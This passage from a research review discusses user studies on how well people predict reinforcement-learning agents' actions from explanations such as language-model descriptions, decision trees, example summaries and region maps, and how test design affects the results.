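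The language model may get the agent's purpose wrong, and participants could not reliably tell which statements were false. The path also covers only the current action. In a separate test, the language model GPT-4 used its own explanations to predict what the rubble-clearing agents would do next. With the path, it was right 80% of the time when the agent was still some way from its goal. When the current action would achieve the goal, it was right only 40% of the time with the path, compared with 65% without it. A label for a region may similarly explain what the agent is doing there without showing what it will do when it has finished, which the arrows of a policy graph could show.

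People's preferences again didn't match how well they predicted. They predicted far better with the explanation based on the path than with the one based on examples, but liked it no better. Some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's behaviour but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. People also preferred the human expert's explanations to the language model's, but didn't predict significantly better with the expert's.

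The best text contained an interpretation that the bare path lacked, so these results don't show that text is better than a drawing. Tambwekar and Gombolay kept the content the same by presenting one decision tree for a car on a three-lane highway in four formats: a drawing of the tree, text from a template, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a short computer program. Each of the 231 participants saw one format and predicted the car's actions before and after studying it. The score also reflected their confidence in each answer.

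People predicted significantly better with the drawing but rated text as more usable, whereas the students in the study by Mishra and colleagues preferred pictures. Before giving the explanation, Tambwekar and Gombolay showed half the participants the car reaching the finish line and the other half the car crashing, with the same policy driving both times. The outcome affected how people judged and used the explanations, so someone who has just seen a crash may read the same map differently.

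Together, the two studies suggest drawing the regions and adding a short description of what the agent is trying to do in each. Neither study tested this combination, and given Anderson and colleagues' results, it may not work better than either explanation alone.

### How people extend examples to new states

People often have to predict an agent from a few examples of its behaviour. They can copy the most similar example, or they can infer the agent's aim and work out what would achieve it. Suppose someone has seen the heater run at half power when it is 5 °C outside and at full power when it is −5 °C. Asked about −3 °C, they might choose full power because −5 °C is the nearer example, or because they think the agent is trying to keep the room comfortable without wasting electricity and full power would achieve that. If a window is open, the nearest example is little help, but knowing the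 agent's aim might suggest an answer.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested which method people use to predict an agent's actions from examples. One program chose the examples most useful to someone who copies similar cases (imitation learning). Another chose examples for someone who works out the agent's rewards and then plans as the agent would (inverse reinforcement learning). Each of the 147 participants saw one set of examples for one task and predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

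In one task, the agent treated simulated HIV patients. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and test results so that medical knowledge would not help. In the other, the agent moved around a grid of coloured squares, some of which gave rewards and others took away points.

| Task | Correct with examples for copying | Correct with examples for working out rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
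| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people said they looked for similar cases, and only one described working out what the treatments were for. This fits the finding that people did significantly better with examples chosen for copying. In the grid task, the choice of examples made no difference, but the method people used apparently did. The 20 people who described working out the rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. People chose their own method, so those who worked out the rewards may have been better at the task or more willing to try.

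The examples contained more information than people used. Computer programs that used the right method for each set of examples answered 67% to 78% of the same HIV questions correctly, and 78% to 100% of the grid questions. One difficulty was deciding which similarities mattered. In the HIV task, some people compared the general shape of the bar charts showing a patient's test results. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to colours.

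A region map could help people who predict by copying similar cases, because its borders show which differences change the agent's behaviour. They would no longer have to judge whether two patients were similar enough. The map would be less useful to someone who tries to work out the agent's aims, unless it also showed value or movement. The borders may be most useful in an unfamiliar task, where people tend to copy. Showing what the agent is seeking and avoiding may be better for a task such as finding a route.

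People can also learn from examples that contain mistakes. In a university thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) adapted a method from mathematics lessons in which students correct a wrong answer. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots choose routes across small grids. One robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough, and the other can save energy by picking up a skateboard. Plain coloured shapes replaced the mud and the skateboard, so people could not rely on common sense.

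Everyone watched the same demonstrations, answered practice questions and received the correct answer after each mistake. The control group (14 people) only predicted the robot's route. A second group (13) also explained its predictions. A third (12) saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study.

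Participants took one test immediately and another 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the correct routes and measured "regret", or how much worse a person's route was than the robot's. If the robot's route loses 6 points and the person's loses 8, the regret is 2. Regret gives some credit to people who nearly understand the robot.

The data supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, in how difficult they found the learning, or in how much they felt they had understood. From the first test to the second, the control group got fewer routes right and the other two groups got more right. In the summary, Narayan treats this as a sign that explaining and correcting mistakes help people remember, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59). Only 30 people took the second test, and five of the 13 people who explained their predictions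 dropped out, compared with two from each of the other groups. If those who had struggled were more likely to leave, their group's average would rise without anyone remembering more.

The written explanations fit Lage and colleagues' results for the coloured grid. Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and they did better than most of the others on both tests. Only two mostly copied the demonstrations, so the thesis can't show which method is better. The delayed test would still be useful in studies of maps, because it would show whether people had learned how the agent behaves or could only look up answers with the map in front of them.

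### What carries over to maps of regions

A region map such as the heater map shows the next action as a colour, whereas a saliency map might only highlight the outdoor temperature and leave the reader to work out the heater's setting. So the poor results for saliency maps are weak evidence of how well people can look up an action on a region map. They are more relevant to questions that the colours don't answer, such as what the agent is trying to achieve, because a reader could misread a region's meaning as confidently as people misread the saliency maps.

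The problem of too much information is more likely to carry over to TripleTree, which produces five maps of the same agent. Someone who only wants to predict the next action might do better with the action map alone, while a developer looking for the cause of a fault might need all five. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest testing these uses separately, since the group that described the agent best did not predict its actions best.

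The choice of test questions matters too. Like Hase and Bansal, Boggess and colleagues tested people on cases they had not explained. They explained why a team of robots had failed to complete a task on one map, then asked for predictions on another. A region map already covers every state, so a comparable test would have to remove the region map first or ask about something it doesn't show.

People's expectations can even decide whether a map appears to help. Suppose that, in ordinary states, people predict an agent correctly 90% of the time without a map and 80% with one, because the map distracts them. In states where the agent does something surprising, the map raises their accuracy from 20% to 70%. The overall result depends on the mixture of states in the test:

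| Share of surprising states | Correct without the map | Correct with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |

The same map would look harmful in one study and very helpful in the other. McCalmon and colleagues' policy graphs had an advantage because they were tested on surprising behaviour. A study of ordinary behaviour could fail to show a real benefit.

Researchers could deal with this by reporting results for ordinary and surprising states separately. They could identify the surprising states by first asking people without a map to predict what the agent will do. They would then need a new group without a map for the comparison. The first group would have got some of the surprising states wrong by chance, so reusing its predictions would make the map look more helpful than it was.
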